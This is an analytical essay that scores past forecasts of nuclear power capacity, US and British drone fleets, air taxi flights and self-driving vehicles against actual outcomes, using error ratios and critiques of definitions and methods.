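By the 1990s forecasters expected very little of nuclear power. In 1994 the EIA forecast that American nuclear capacity would fall from 99 GW to 91 GW by 2010. It assumed that four unfinished reactors would open, that no newly ordered reactor would start up before 2010, and that every existing reactor would close when its 40-year licence ran out, which meant 20 closures. It was right about newly ordered reactors but wrong about closures, because owners renewed their licences. Capacity was 100 GW in mid-2007, which gives the forecast an error ratio of 0.91.

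This was a defensible guess in 1994, when nobody had yet completed a licence renewal, the regulator expected the necessary studies to cost about $30 million per plant, and the owners of one plant had put off their application indefinitely. It was harder to defend a few years later. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, said in 2005 that people familiar with the industry had for several years expected most American reactors to apply for renewal. Yet the EIA's projections of world nuclear power for 2000 stayed below the actual level even in the 1999 edition, mostly because the American figures were too low.

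Owners also got more electricity from the reactors they had. The IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power* (2007) reports that the average capacity factor, a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year, rose from 67.7% in 1990 to 81.4% in 2005. The IAEA calculates that this was equivalent to adding about 74 new reactors of 1 GW each. Countries connected or reconnected only 18 GW to the grid from 2000 to 2005. A forecast of capacity in gigawatts does not include this gain, so a forecaster could be right about the number of reactors and still underestimate the electricity they would supply. The better performance also gave owners more reason to keep old plants open.

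Several forecasts for 2020 date from this period, and they can be compared directly:

| Forecaster and year of publication | World capacity forecast for 2020 (GW) | Outcome (GW) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA, 2000 | 303 | 393 net | 0.77 |
| IEA, 2000 | 323 | 415 gross | 0.78 |
| Uranium Institute, 2000 | 395 | 398 net | 0.99 |
| EIA, 2002 | 359 | 393 net | 0.91 |
| EIA, 2005 | 411 | 393 net | 1.05 |

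The EIA raised its forecast by 108 GW in five years, from too low to slightly too high. It explained that in earlier editions it had expected few new reactors to be built and old ones to close at the end of their planned lives.

The Uranium Institute, a trade body that later became the World Nuclear Association, came within 1% of the 2020 total of 398 GW. It had an obvious interest in a high forecast, but in 2000 the high forecast was the accurate one. The 398 GW includes Japanese reactors that had produced nothing since the Fukushima accident of 2011. The IAEA now lists 23 reactors, with 19.7 GW, as "suspended". Subtracting about that much from the 2020 total changes the Institute's ratio to 1.04, still very good for a forecast twenty years ahead. Some of this accuracy must be luck, since nobody in 2000 could have allowed for Fukushima. The IEA's ratio also improves, from 0.78 to about 0.82,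 because its outcome figure evidently includes the idle reactors too. The World Nuclear Association chose the comparison to show that the IEA underrates nuclear power, but one edition of one outlook is weak evidence for that.

These errors look small partly because a large fleet already existed. The world had roughly 350 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. The EIA's forecast that year implied that capacity would fall by almost 50 GW by 2020, but it rose by about 40 GW.

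### The revival forecasts

From about 2005, rising gas prices and concern about climate change led agencies to expect nuclear power to grow again. In its 2005 reference case, the EIA projected that the world's reactors would supply 3,270 TWh in 2025, up from 2,560 TWh in 2002. The actual figure for 2025 was 2,702 TWh, according to World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). The error ratio is 1.2, but the EIA's projected growth of 710 TWh was five times the actual growth of about 140 TWh. The EIA also forecast 422 GW of capacity in 2025, when the actual figure was 377 GW, or 397 GW including suspended reactors.

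The IAEA has published a low and a high projection every year since 1981, and states that over the past decade nuclear development "has remained within the range of projections described in prior editions". The ranges for 2030 are a good test of this, because only a few years remain and reactors take a long time to build. The 2007 range comes from *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007), the 2008 range from the IAEA's *Nuclear's Great Expectations*, and the 2013 range from World Nuclear News' *IAEA foresees continued growth in nuclear capacity* (2013). The last two columns show how much net capacity the world would have to add each year from 2026 to 2030 to reach the low projection.

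| Edition | Range for 2030 (GW) | GW a year needed, from 377 GW | GW a year needed, counting suspended reactors as operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 447–679 | 14 | 10 |
| 2008 | 473–748 | 19 | 15 |
| 2013 | 435–722 | 12 | 8 |

The world added an average of 5.9 GW of nuclear capacity a year over the five years to 2024, before subtracting closures, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*. The IAEA's total did not grow in 2025. If builders keep adding 5.9 GW a year, no reactors close and every suspended reactor restarts, the world will have about 426 GW at the end of 2030, below the low case in all three editions.

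Reactor construction could speed up. The IEA counted nearly 90 GW under construction in mid-2026, the most in more than 35 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026). If all of it opened by the end of 2030 and nothing closed, total capacity would be about 467 GW. That would reach the 2007 and 2013 low cases but fall just short of the 2008 low case unless idle reactors also restarted. The IEA's Current Policies Scenario has capacity growing by an average of 15 GW a year from 2024 to 2035. That growth would put the older low cases within reach, but reactors would have to be built much faster than they are now.

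The IAEA's claim therefore holds so far for the 2020 edition, whose low case had capacity falling to 363 GW by 2050, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA forecasts doubling of nuclear capacity by 2050 in 'high case'* reports. Because that edition's range includes a decline, it also covers flat capacity. The EIA's 2005 range for 2025, 297 to 570 GW, contained the outcome for the same reason. The IAEA's claim probably does not hold for its 2007, 2008 and 2013 editions, in which even the low case had capacity growing by at least 60 GW.

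Those low cases were supposed to be cautious. The IAEA said the 2007 one counted only plants under construction or firmly planned. For the low case in *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power Estimates for the Period up to 2030* (2008), the agency assumed that public opposition, weak demand and financing problems would persist in most countries. These assumptions did not allow enough for the possibility that governments would shut working reactors. In 2007 Japan had 48 GW of nuclear capacity and Germany had 20 GW. After Fukushima, Japan took its whole fleet offline and has restarted only part of it, and Germany has closed every reactor.

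The 2008 edition also carries a disclaimer that its estimates are "not intended to be predictive" and do not cover every possible future. That position is reasonable, but an agency that takes it can't also cite the outcomes that fell inside its ranges as evidence of their quality. Doing so treats the estimates as forecasts, in which case the outcomes outside the ranges count as well.

### The 2026 projections

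The IAEA has raised its nuclear power projections six years in a row. The latest edition projects between 641 and 1,045 GW of capacity in 2050, according to *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (Hunt, 2026). Comparing this with earlier editions shows how much projections for a single year can change. The 2013 figures are from a presentation by the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, and the 2023 figures are from Daily Energy Insider's *IAEA annual report outlines growth projections for nuclear power*.

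| Edition | Low case for 2050 (GW) | High case for 2050 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 440 | 1,113 |
| 2020 | 363 | 715 |
| 2023 | 458 | 890 |
| 2025 | 561 | 992 |
| 2026 | 641 | 1,045 |

Between 2020 and 2026 the low case rose by 77%, while operating capacity barely changed. *Doubling of nuclear capacity by 2050 requires 'concerted action', says IAEA* (World Nuclear News, 2021) put capacity at 393 GW in 2020. The total was 377 GW in 2025, a fall probably due to the IAEA listing suspended reactors separately. The revisions were driven by new policies, higher expected demand for electricity and development banks becoming more willing to lend. These may prove to be good reasons, but evidence of this kind has shifted nuclear forecasts before, upward after the 1973 oil shock and downward after Chernobyl and Fukushima.

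Builders would have to complete reactors two and a half times as fast as they have recently to reach the low case for 2060, which assumes that current trends continue. The low case requires 521 GW of new capacity in 35 years, or about 15 GW a year, because owners will retire almost two-thirds of today's reactors by 2060. That is about the average rate of the 1970s and 1980s, when the world added 301 GW in twenty years. The high case requires 1,017 GW, or 29 GW a year.

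Small modular reactors, which have a capacity of up to 300 megawatts and which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories, account for 120 GW of the new capacity in the low case. That would take at least 400 reactors, and the first few are only now operating or under construction. Their share of new capacity in the low case rose from 5% in the 2025 edition, which projected to 2050, to 23% in the 2026 edition, which projects to 2060. The later date explains some of the increase, but the low case, which is meant to represent business as usual, now depends on a technology with almost no commercial track record.

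The IEA has also raised its Current Policies Scenario for 2050, from 728 to 825 GW (gross) in one year, and it describes the effect of the 2026 energy crisis in the Middle East as "an echo of the 1970s". The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because Goodman and Krymm expected an oil shock to lead to growth of 16% a year, whereas the IAEA's range for 2050 requires only 2 to 4%. At those rates, the projections could not be wrong by a factor of ten. But an outcome below the range is quite possible, so a government deciding how many nuclear engineers to train should not treat 641 GW as a minimum.

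## Drone forecasts in the United States and Britain

Drone forecasts can be checked much sooner than nuclear ones. The FAA forecasts the number of small drones only about five years ahead, publishes a new edition every year, and runs the register used to check the forecasts. Their accuracy is still hard to judge because the register can produce two very different counts of the same drones.

The FAA forecasts commercial and recreational drones separately. Its commercial category covers drones from 0.55 to 55 pounds registered for anything other than recreational flying. Owners have had to register each commercial drone since April 2016. Recreational fliers mostly register themselves rather than their drones, so the FAA has to estimate how many drones they own.

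### The FAA's record, edition by edition

This table compares fleet forecasts with the number of commercial drones ever registered by the end of the forecast year, the count the FAA long used to score its own forecasts. It compares sales forecasts with new registrations during the year, the closest available measure.

| Edition | Year forecast | Quantity counted | Base case | Outcome | Error ratio |
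|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2017 | Active commercial drones | 10,000 | 110,604 | 0.09 |
| 2016 | 2020 | Commercial drones sold in the year | 2,700,000 | about 94,000 | 29 |
| 2016 | 2020 | Commercial fleet | 542,500 | 488,043 | 1.11 |
| 2017 | 2021 | Commercial fleet | 442,000 | 622,055 | 0.71 |
| 2018 | 2022 | Commercial fleet | 451,800 | 726,936 | 0.62 |
| 2019 | 2023 | Commercial fleet | 835,211 | 842,460 | 0.99 |
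| 2021 | 2025 | Commercial fleet | 835,000 | 1,074,451 | 0.78 |

The earliest forecasts were far too low. Schoffstall, writing for CNSNews, quotes the 2012 edition's prediction of "roughly 10,000 active commercial UASs in five years" (UAS is the FAA's term for a drone and its controls). In the same passage, markets were to develop "once enabled" by regulation, so the five years may have been meant to start later. Counting from 2016, when commercial registration opened, would make the error even larger. Garvey and Salerno, in *Seven Million UAS Predicted By 2030*, cite an even older forecast of 25,000 small drones in American airspace by 2020 and 30,000 by 2030. That implied an increase of 5,000 drones over the 2020s, fewer than commercial owners registered in an average month of 2020.

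### Two forecasts for 2020

The 2016 edition contained two incompatible forecasts for commercial drones, one of sales and one of fleet size. The FAA expected businesses to buy 600,000 drones in 2016 and 2.7 million in 2020, and hobbyists to buy 1.9 million and 4.3 million, as General Aviation News' *FAA releases 2016 to 2036 Aerospace Forecast* (2016) reports. The market analysts Teal Group forecast a commercial fleet of 32,800 drones in 2016 and 542,500 in 2020, according to Aviation Today (2016).

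The size of a fleet is roughly annual sales multiplied by the number of years each machine lasts. The average commercial drone would have had to last about ten weeks for both 2020 figures to hold, and less than three weeks for the 2016 figures. A later FAA survey suggests that drones last about three years on average.

*FAA Projections Reflect Deep Uncertainty about the Effect of Regulations* (2016), from the Mercatus Center, which favours light regulation, called the two forecasts "wildly inconsistent". It concluded that the FAA's rules were too burdensome, since even the FAA couldn't tell how they would affect the industry. But it also notes that both forecasts assumed drones would fly only in daytime and within the pilot's sight, with one drone per pilot, so a difference in assumed rules can't explain the gap. The forecasters may have disagreed about how much those limits would matter,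 but that is a disagreement about demand and doesn't show that the limits were wrong.

Teal Group's forecast was much more accurate than the sales forecast. It was 11% above the number of drones registered by the end of 2020, although McNabb (2016), in *FAA Aerospace Forecast*, quotes the FAA's warning that the forecast was "highly uncertain". The sales forecast was too high from the start. Owners registered fewer commercial drones in nearly five years than the FAA had expected them to buy in 2016 alone. Some buyers never register their drones, so the true ratio for 2020 is lower than 29, but only extraordinary non-compliance would make the forecast accurate.

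Import records are another check on the combined forecast of 7 million sales, because most drones sold in the United States come from abroad. Customs officials began counting drones separately only in 2022. The highest annual total since then was about 1.03 million imports in 2023, including tiny drones exempt from recreational registration.

The 7 million figure became famous, but some of the press misreported what it measured. IndustryWeek's *FAA* reported that "an estimated 7 million drones will fly in U.S. skies by 2020" and that 2.5 million would be in use by the end of 2016, but both numbers were sales forecasts. Fortune's *Drone Sales Are About To Go Crazy* (Vanian, 2016) correctly described them as sales, as did the business aviation association NBAA (2016), which specified that the 7 million were annual. Garvey and Salerno's article also described them as sales, but its headline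 gave the date as 2030. Aviation Today mixed the two forecasts, reporting that hobbyists would generate 90% of the demand for Teal Group's fleet. In the FAA text that McNabb quotes, the 90% refers to cheaper models within the commercial fleet, costing about $2,500 each.

The FAA's figure of 7 million drones was a sales forecast, so people who remember it as a forecast of the number in use will misjudge the agency's accuracy. The FAA is partly to blame for the confusion because it published sales and fleet figures in the same report without reconciling them.

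### From the 2018 miss to the 2023 hit

In 2017 the FAA dropped the sales forecast and published one fleet forecast with low and high cases. ENR, a construction trade magazine, gives the range for 2021 as 238,000 to 1.616 million drones. The actual fleet of 622,055 fell within that range, but the high case was almost seven times the low one. Such a wide range would have been little help to an office deciding how many staff it needed to handle drone operations.

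The 2018 edition forecast 158,900 commercial drones for the end of that year, but owners had registered about 277,000 by then, already more than the 229,400 it forecast for the end of 2019. DroneLife (2019) quotes the FAA's admission that it "fell short by almost 80 percent". The shortfall was actually 75% of the forecast, an error ratio of 0.57. The forecast of growth was less accurate still. The FAA expected about 48,000 more drones during the year, and owners registered about 167,000.

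The FAA's forecast for 2018 was too low because registrations jumped from about 4,600 a month up to the end of 2017 to 14,600 a month in 2018, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2022). The forecast was close to what the old monthly pace would have produced. Assuming that the fleet would keep growing at its 2017 rate would have been more accurate. The registered fleet grew from 42,000 to 110,604 that year, and another year at the same rate gives about 291,000, a forecast-to-actual ratio of 1.05. But over the edition's full five years the same rule gives 14 million drones, so it could not have replaced the FAA's judgement at longer horizons.

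After unexpectedly fast growth in 2018, the FAA raised its forecasts. FAA (2019) projected that the commercial fleet would grow by 24.7% a year, tripling from 277,386 to 835,211 by 2023. The FAA's *Emerging Aviation Entrants* reports a count of 842,460 at the end of 2023. The five-year error of 1% was unusually small for a young technology, and smaller than the FAA's usual error for airline passengers. The forecast was also more accurate than two simple benchmarks. A forecast of no change would have been 0.33 times the actual count, and one that continued adding drones at 2018's record pace would have been about 1.37 times.

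Later editions suggest that luck had a large part in this:

| Edition | Forecast for 2023 | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 835,211 | 0.99 |
| 2021 | 729,000 | 0.87 |
| 2022 | 757,000 | 0.90 |
| 2023 | 805,448 | 0.96 |

All three of these later editions were less accurate than the 2019 one, even though the FAA had better information when it made them. Registrations slowed to about 7,850 a month in 2020, and the FAA cut its forecasts. Registrations then recovered to about 10,400 a month in 2023. The 2019 forecast implied an average of 9,300 a month, and the slump and recovery happened to average out near that.

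The FAA's one-year-ahead forecasts of total registrations look accurate after 2018. Its errors for 2020 to 2023 were all about 4 or 5%, which it called "within the bounds of reasonableness". New registrations are a stricter test, because most of the next year's total is already in the register when the forecast comes out. In the 2022 edition, the FAA expected about 77,000 new registrations during the year, and owners made 105,000. In the following edition, it expected 79,000, and owners made 116,000. The FAA thus missed between a quarter and a third of new registrations in both years, even though the 2022 edition came out in June, when part of the year had already passed.

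### What the register counts

The FAA's 2026 edition reports 424,516 active commercial drones at the end of 2025 and 1,074,451 ever registered, both from the same register.

The larger number is a running total of new registrations, including those later cancelled or expired. The smaller number counts only active registrations. A commercial registration lasts three years, and the FAA subtracts one from the active count when an owner cancels a registration or lets it expire. Renewing on time leaves the count unchanged, while renewing after expiry adds the drone back.

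When the FAA made its 2017 forecast, the two counts were nearly the same because no registrations had yet expired. They separated after December 2020, the first renewal date once a court case and a new law had delayed the process. The FAA then had the data to calculate an active fleet, and its earlier forecasts look very different against it:

| Edition | Year forecast | Base case | Ratio to drones ever registered | Active drones | Ratio to active drones |
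|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2021 | 442,000 | 0.71 | 328,000 | 1.35 |
| 2018 | 2022 | 451,800 | 0.62 | 328,000 | 1.38 |
| 2019 | 2023 | 835,211 | 0.99 | 361,000 | 2.31 |
| 2021 | 2025 | 835,000 | 0.78 | 424,516 | 1.97 |

Every underestimate becomes an overestimate, and the best forecast in the series becomes the worst.

The running total is a fairer test of the forecasters' skill, because the FAA says that it based its early forecasts only on trends in new registrations. The active count matters more for judging whether the forecasts were useful. The FAA called the number a "fleet", and a reader planning for traffic would have taken that to mean drones that people could still fly. Although the forecasters could not have known the renewal rate in 2017, they knew that drones crash and wear out.

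The FAA's later forecasts of the active fleet have also been too low. In its 2022 edition, the FAA forecast 339,000 active commercial drones in 2025, a forecast-to-outcome ratio of 0.80, and in its 2024 edition it forecast 371,000, a ratio of 0.87. When forecast and outcome count the same thing, the FAA has mostly underestimated commercial drones since 2017. The apparent overestimates come from comparing a forecast of one count with the outcome for the other.

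A smaller change of definition affects even the 2023 result. The 2021 edition of the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* left cancelled registrations out of its total, while later editions included them. The published total rose by 134,000 during 2021, although owners registered only about 102,000 new drones. The difference of about 32,000 nearly equals the FAA's reported forecast error for that year, so the change of definition probably explains much or all of the error. The 2023 edition implies that owners had cancelled roughly 85,000 commercial registrations by the end of 2022. If the 2019 edition also left out cancellations, its forecast for 2023 was about 10% too high instead of 1% too low, which would still be good but not exceptional.

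Even the active count doesn't measure how many drones are used for commercial work. An owner can wreck a drone and leave its registration in place, or keep flying one whose registration has lapsed. In the FAA's survey for 2025, 27% of operators on the commercial register had flown only for fun that year and 8% had not flown at all.

Editions have also become harder to compare because the FAA changed what its base case measures. Until 2024 it used the running total for the base case and the active fleet for the low case. The 2026 edition uses the active fleet for the base case and the running total for the high case. This change lowered the base case for 2028 from 1.12 million to about 507,000, even though the actual active fleet grew. A reader who saw only the two base cases would wrongly conclude that the FAA had become more pessimistic about drones.

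### Hobby drones and pilots

Over the same years, the FAA at first made the opposite error for hobbyists, even within the same edition, though it used similar methods for similar machines. In 2017 it forecast more than 3.5 million recreational drones by 2021, about 2.2 times its later estimate of 1.58 million. Its 2018 forecast of 2.4 million for 2022 was 1.4 times the later estimate. In 2019 it overcorrected, and its forecast of 1.4 million for 2023 was about a fifth too low.

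These figures for recreational drones are uncertain. The FAA used to multiply the number of people who had ever registered by about 1.16 drones. It now multiplies current registrants by an average from its survey, and puts the active fleet in 2025 at 1.55 million in one place and 1.59 million in another. But its stated averages, 2.8 drones for most registrants and 5.0 for those with larger fleets, give only about 0.96 million. The 1.59 million figure is close to the result of assuming 4.9 drones for every registrant, an average the FAA gives elsewhere. Until the FAA explains the discrepancy, the new estimate is not a reliable basis for scoring old forecasts.

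Pilot forecasts were more accurate, partly because two errors cancelled out. Airport Technology reports that the 2018 edition forecast 301,000 certified remote pilots in 2022, up from 73,673 in 2017. The actual figure was about 305,000. The FAA had forecast too few registered drones, but it had also assumed that the ratio of pilots to drones would stay at 0.67. The ratio fell to 0.42, which almost exactly offset the underestimate of drones.

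The 2019 edition used the new ratio and forecast 349,358 pilots in 2023 (NBAA, 2019), about 5% below the actual 368,883. More recent forecasts have also been too low. In 2024 the FAA expected about 472,000 pilots by 2028, but the number had passed 493,000 by the end of 2025. The FAA now assumes 1.16 pilots for each active drone, so any error in its fleet forecast will again carry over to its pilot forecast unless a change in the actual ratio offsets it.

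### PwC's forecasts for Britain

Britain's best-known drone forecasts come from the consultancy PwC. Its 2018 report, *Skies Without Limits*, forecast 76,000 drones in British skies by 2030 and a £42 billion gain to the economy. The 2022 edition gave a best case of more than 900,000 drones by 2030 and put the gain at £45 billion.

The number of drones therefore rose about twelvefold while the benefit rose by 7%. The benefit per drone fell from about £550,000 in the first report to £50,000 in the second. Part of the increase in drones comes from comparing a forecast with a best case, but if the benefit depended much on the number of drones, it should still have risen far more. Either PwC sharply lowered the value it expected from each drone, or the £42 billion and £45 billion depend mainly on other assumptions, such as how much money drones would save each industry. In both cases, even a correct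 forecast of the number of drones would not show that the economic gain was real.

Neither forecast can be checked before 2030, but a comparison with American figures shows how different they are. The United States had about 1.2 active commercial drones per thousand people at the end of 2025. PwC's 2018 figure equals about 1.1 per thousand in Britain, which looks plausible for commercial drones alone. The 2022 figure equals 13 per thousand, nearly double the American level even when that includes the FAA's high estimate of recreational drones. To reach 13 per thousand, Britain would need a far larger drone boom than the American one or a much broader definition of a drone.

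The British forecast will be hard to check against official registrations in 2030 because British owners, like American hobbyists, register once for all their drones rather than registering each one. An evaluator would have to multiply the number of registered operators by an estimate of how many drones each has, and the same step makes the American recreational figures uncertain.

### Air taxis and the undated "Year 1"

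The FAA also forecasts flights by air taxis and similar new aircraft, many of them electric and able to take off vertically. It counts from "Year 1", the year they enter service, but doesn't say when that will be.

| Edition | Flights in Year 1 | Flights in Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 295,530 | 3,881,730 |
| 2026 | 24,600 | 1,615,000 |

Within two years the FAA cut its forecast for Year 1 by a factor of 12 and its forecast for Year 6 by a factor of 2.4. The new numbers draw on a study by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and start with seven aircraft in two metropolitan areas. The older ones came from other FAA-sponsored research, and the FAA admitted that projecting demand for a service that didn't exist was "somewhat hypothetical and arbitrary". In the 2024 table, for example, flights grow by the same 67% every year, and the low case is the base case minus 30%, so the gap between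 the two cases doesn't measure how uncertain the forecasters were.

Leaving out the date is justifiable on practical grounds, because the start depends on when the FAA certifies the aircraft, and a forecaster may know more about demand than about when certification will finish. Once service begins, evaluators can check the 2026 forecast of 24,600 flights, growth of four and a half times in the following year, and a spread to 32 metropolitan areas by Year 6. They must first decide what Year 1 means. The FAA defines it as the year of entry into service, but describes the 24,600 flights as those of the "first full year". These periods would differ if, for example, the first paying passenger flew in November.

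However, nobody can show that the table was too early, because a delay in the start of service moves every forecast back with it. The table forecasts 1.6 million flights in 2032 if service starts in 2027, but about 335,000 if it starts in 2030. The forecast would count as equally accurate in either case, even though an office hiring air traffic staff for 2032 would face a nearly fivefold difference in flights.

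The 2024 edition said that service was likely to begin between 2025 and 2027, and cited research that put revenue at about $150 million in around 2025 or 2026. The 2026 edition says the leading manufacturers still plan to launch in 2026 or 2027, so the revenue estimate was too early, at least for 2025. The FAA could keep its undated table and still be accountable for timing if it also published the probability that service will begin by the end of each calendar year.

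## Self-driving vehicle forecasts

Unlike the FAA's air taxi forecast, which had no date, many forecasts of self-driving cars named years that have now passed. They are still hard to score because "self-driving" can mean a car that keeps its lane while the driver watches or a car with no driver.

### What counts as self-driving

Most forecasters now use a scale from the engineering society SAE that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, such as a traffic jam, and the driver must take over on request. A Level 4 car is "fully responsible for driving within specified environments" (Connected Places Catapult, *A glimpse into the near-future of autonomous road transport*) and needs no driver there. A Level 5 car could go anywhere a person could drive. Robotaxis, which carry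 paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, are Level 4 because they keep to a defined area.

The consultancy McKinsey wrote in *Automotive revolution* (2016) that about half of new cars in 2030 could be "highly autonomous" and about 15% "fully autonomous". It was using an older scale from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, with a top level of 4. "Highly autonomous" there apparently means that the driver must be ready to take over. McKinsey's later *Gauging the disruptive power of robo taxis in autonomous driving* gives SAE's names for Levels 3, 4 and 5 as conditional, high and full automation. A reader who confused the two scales would mistake the 2016 forecast of highly autonomous cars for a forecast of driverless cars.

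Forecasters also combine different levels of automation in a single figure. China's 2020 industry roadmap, drawn up by the country's society of automotive engineers, aimed for half of new cars in 2025 to be at Level 2 or 3. Carmakers could meet that goal without selling any cars that drive themselves unwatched. Claudel and Ratti (2015) cite a forecast from the analysts IHS of 11.8 million autonomous cars sold in 2035, which includes cars with driver controls. The consultancy BCG was more careful in 2015, forecasting sales of 14.5 million vehicles with autonomous features in 2025 and specifying that only 600,000 of them, about 4%, would be fully autonomous.

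### What ministers and public bodies expected

Anthony Foxx, US Transportation Secretary from 2013 to 2017, made three predictions in little more than a year. At the Frankfurt motor show in 2015, he expected driverless cars to be in use all over the world within ten years, according to Driverless Future's *US Secretary of Transportation*. In August 2016 he said that people might be able to get into an autonomous car in five years or less. That November, he told Warren (2016) in *The future of America is driverless*, "By 2021, we will see autonomous vehicles in operation across the country". He predicted that families would call a car from home to take them to work or school, and that his daughter, who would turn 16 that year, would use such a service instead of getting a driving licence.

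The August prediction was right, because Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. The November prediction was wrong, because hardly anyone outside Phoenix could call such a car in 2021. Both predictions concerned the same technology and year, but the first required only that some people could take a ride, while the second required a service in most of the country. The headline on the August interview, BuzzFeed News' *Self-Driving Cars Will Go Mainstream In 5 Years, Transportation Secretary Says*, did not make this distinction. Foxx never gave a number of cars or riders, so nobody can calculate an error ratio for his predictions.

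In its November 2017 budget, the British government set a target of having fully self-driving cars, with no human operator, on the roads by 2021. Parliament did not pass the law needed to authorise such cars until 2024.

The British government also paid for numerical forecasts. The Transport Systems Catapult, a publicly funded innovation centre that later became the Connected Places Catapult, produced them with two consultancies. The 2017 edition put the British market for connected and autonomous vehicles at £28 billion in 2035, or 3% of a world market of £907 billion, according to Cambridge Econometrics' *Transport ‘revolution’ worth £28bn to the UK by 2035*. The 2020 edition raised the British figure to £41.7 billion, and the UK government announced that investment in the field could create nearly 40,000 jobs. Fleet World reports that the 2020 edition also included a forecast that 40%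 of new British cars in 2035 would have self-driving capabilities.

The British estimate rose, but the world estimate fell to £650 billion in Connected Places Catapult's *Market Forecast for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. If the two editions count the same things, Britain's expected share of the world market doubled from 3% to 6% in three years, during which no British company ran a driverless service. The increase might reflect better data on what British drivers buy. But a public body meant to promote the industry had reason to welcome it, and a minister presented the new figure at a technology trade show.

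Both forecasts are for 2035, and what they count will make them hard to assess even then. Transport Systems Catapult's *Market Forecast for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* defines the technologies as those that make a vehicle "autonomous and/or connected". A car with an internet connection and lane-keeping could therefore add to the total in pounds even though it still needs a driver.

### What consultancies expected

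BCG's 2015 forecast gave a date for each self-driving feature. Cars would steer themselves within one highway lane from 2015 or 2016, park themselves by 2017, change lanes on highways in 2018, handle city streets at low speed in 2022, and drive themselves almost anywhere by 2025. The first date was accurate, since by mid-2016 American regulators were already investigating a fatal crash in a Tesla with its Autopilot switched on. The 2025 date was too early, because private buyers could still get Level 3 cars at most that year. The only vehicles that drove with nobody responsible behind the wheel were robotaxis, and companies added perhaps a few thousand of them in 2025. BCG had forecast sales of 600,000, which was more than a hundred times too high.

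BCG checked its adoption rate against history. Ordinary cruise control took 15 to 18 years to reach a quarter of new American cars, and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, had reached about 6% after nine years. BCG concluded that autonomous features would also need 15 to 20 years to reach 25% of sales. The comparison is sensible, but it covers only how fast people buy a feature once carmakers can sell it. BCG relied on interviews and carmakers' announcements, including one from Mercedes for 2025, to estimate when full autonomy would be ready.

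BCG's five alternative scenarios also left out the possibility that engineers would need another ten years to develop the technology. The scenarios varied what buyers would give up to afford autonomy, what they would save, how cities would treat robotaxis, what regulators would require, and how the public would react to a terrible accident. Four of the five raised the forecast.

BCG's *The Reimagined Car* (Collie, Rose and colleagues, 2017) forecast that fleets of shared, electric, driverless cars would carry nearly 25% of American car passenger miles by 2030. Its model combined traffic data from 100 cities with a survey of more than 6,000 people to calculate which trips a fleet owner could serve profitably. A ride would cost 55 to 70 cents a mile in the largest cities, compared with $1.22 for a private car. In the same year, the think tank RethinkX forecast that such fleets would provide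 95% of American passenger miles within ten years of regulators approving them. Like the FAA's "Year 1", the ten years start with an event instead of a fixed date, although the report's title named the decade 2020 to 2030.

McKinsey's *Automotive revolution* forecast that "up to" 15% of new cars could be fully autonomous in 2030 in a "progressive scenario", once technical and regulatory problems had been solved. It is often quoted as forecasting 15%, without these qualifications. Unlike BCG, McKinsey also included a low-disruption scenario in which engineers had not fully solved those problems. By 2024, the trade publisher Just Auto reported that only 250,000 Level 4 and 5 vehicles were expected to be sold worldwide in 2030. With about 80 million new cars sold a year, that is 0.3%, or one-fiftieth of McKinsey's upper figure.

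McKinsey later surveyed industry insiders three times, and the dates they forecast moved between surveys. The results appear, in order, in *What’s next for autonomous vehicles?*, *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, and *Where to next?*.

| Survey | Robotaxis at large scale | Years away | Fully autonomous trucks | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2026 or later | 5 or more | 2026 or later | 5 or more |
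| 2023 | 2030 | 7 | 2028–2031 | 5–8 |
| 2025 | 2030 | 5 | 2032 | 7 |

Over four years, the expected wait for robotaxis at scale did not shrink, and the wait for trucks grew. (McKinsey's 2025 article gives the 2023 answer for robotaxis as 2029, which would mean the date slipped again.) In 2021, people from start-ups named earlier dates than people from established carmakers. This fits the idea that people who need investors forecast optimistically, but start-ups may also attract people who sincerely believe the technology is close.

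Companies' own promises were no better. Ford, for example, said in August 2016 that it would mass-produce autonomous vehicles by 2021.

### Cautious forecasts

Some forecasters were sceptical when excitement was at its height. In *Ten ways autonomous driving could redefine the automotive world* (2015), McKinsey considered it unlikely that any vehicle on public roads would be fully autonomous by 2020 to 2022. This was right for cars that can drive anywhere, but wrong for cars that need no driver within a limited area, which Waymo was running in Phoenix within that period. McKinsey also expected highway trucks to be the first fully autonomous vehicles on public roads, but taxis came first.

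The 300 executives polled at a Bloomberg New Energy Finance conference also did well. Greentech Media reports that nearly 75% of them thought Americans would be unable to buy a Level 5 car before 2030, while carmakers were announcing much earlier dates for Level 4. Because Level 4 and Level 5 cars are different products, the executives may have disagreed with the carmakers less than it seems.

Forecasts could also be too cautious. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service with fixed pick-up points would open in a major American city no earlier than 2021, and that one letting riders choose their pick-up points, even within a limited area, would open no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024, so on a plain reading his second date was about eight years too late.

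The cars still need occasional help from people, though nobody is driving them the rest of the time. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that in California, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about four times per hundred rides. That is about once every 200 miles. Brooks's 2018 list also predicted that a more developed taxi service would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028, which still looks likely to be right.

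### Where deployment stands in late 2026

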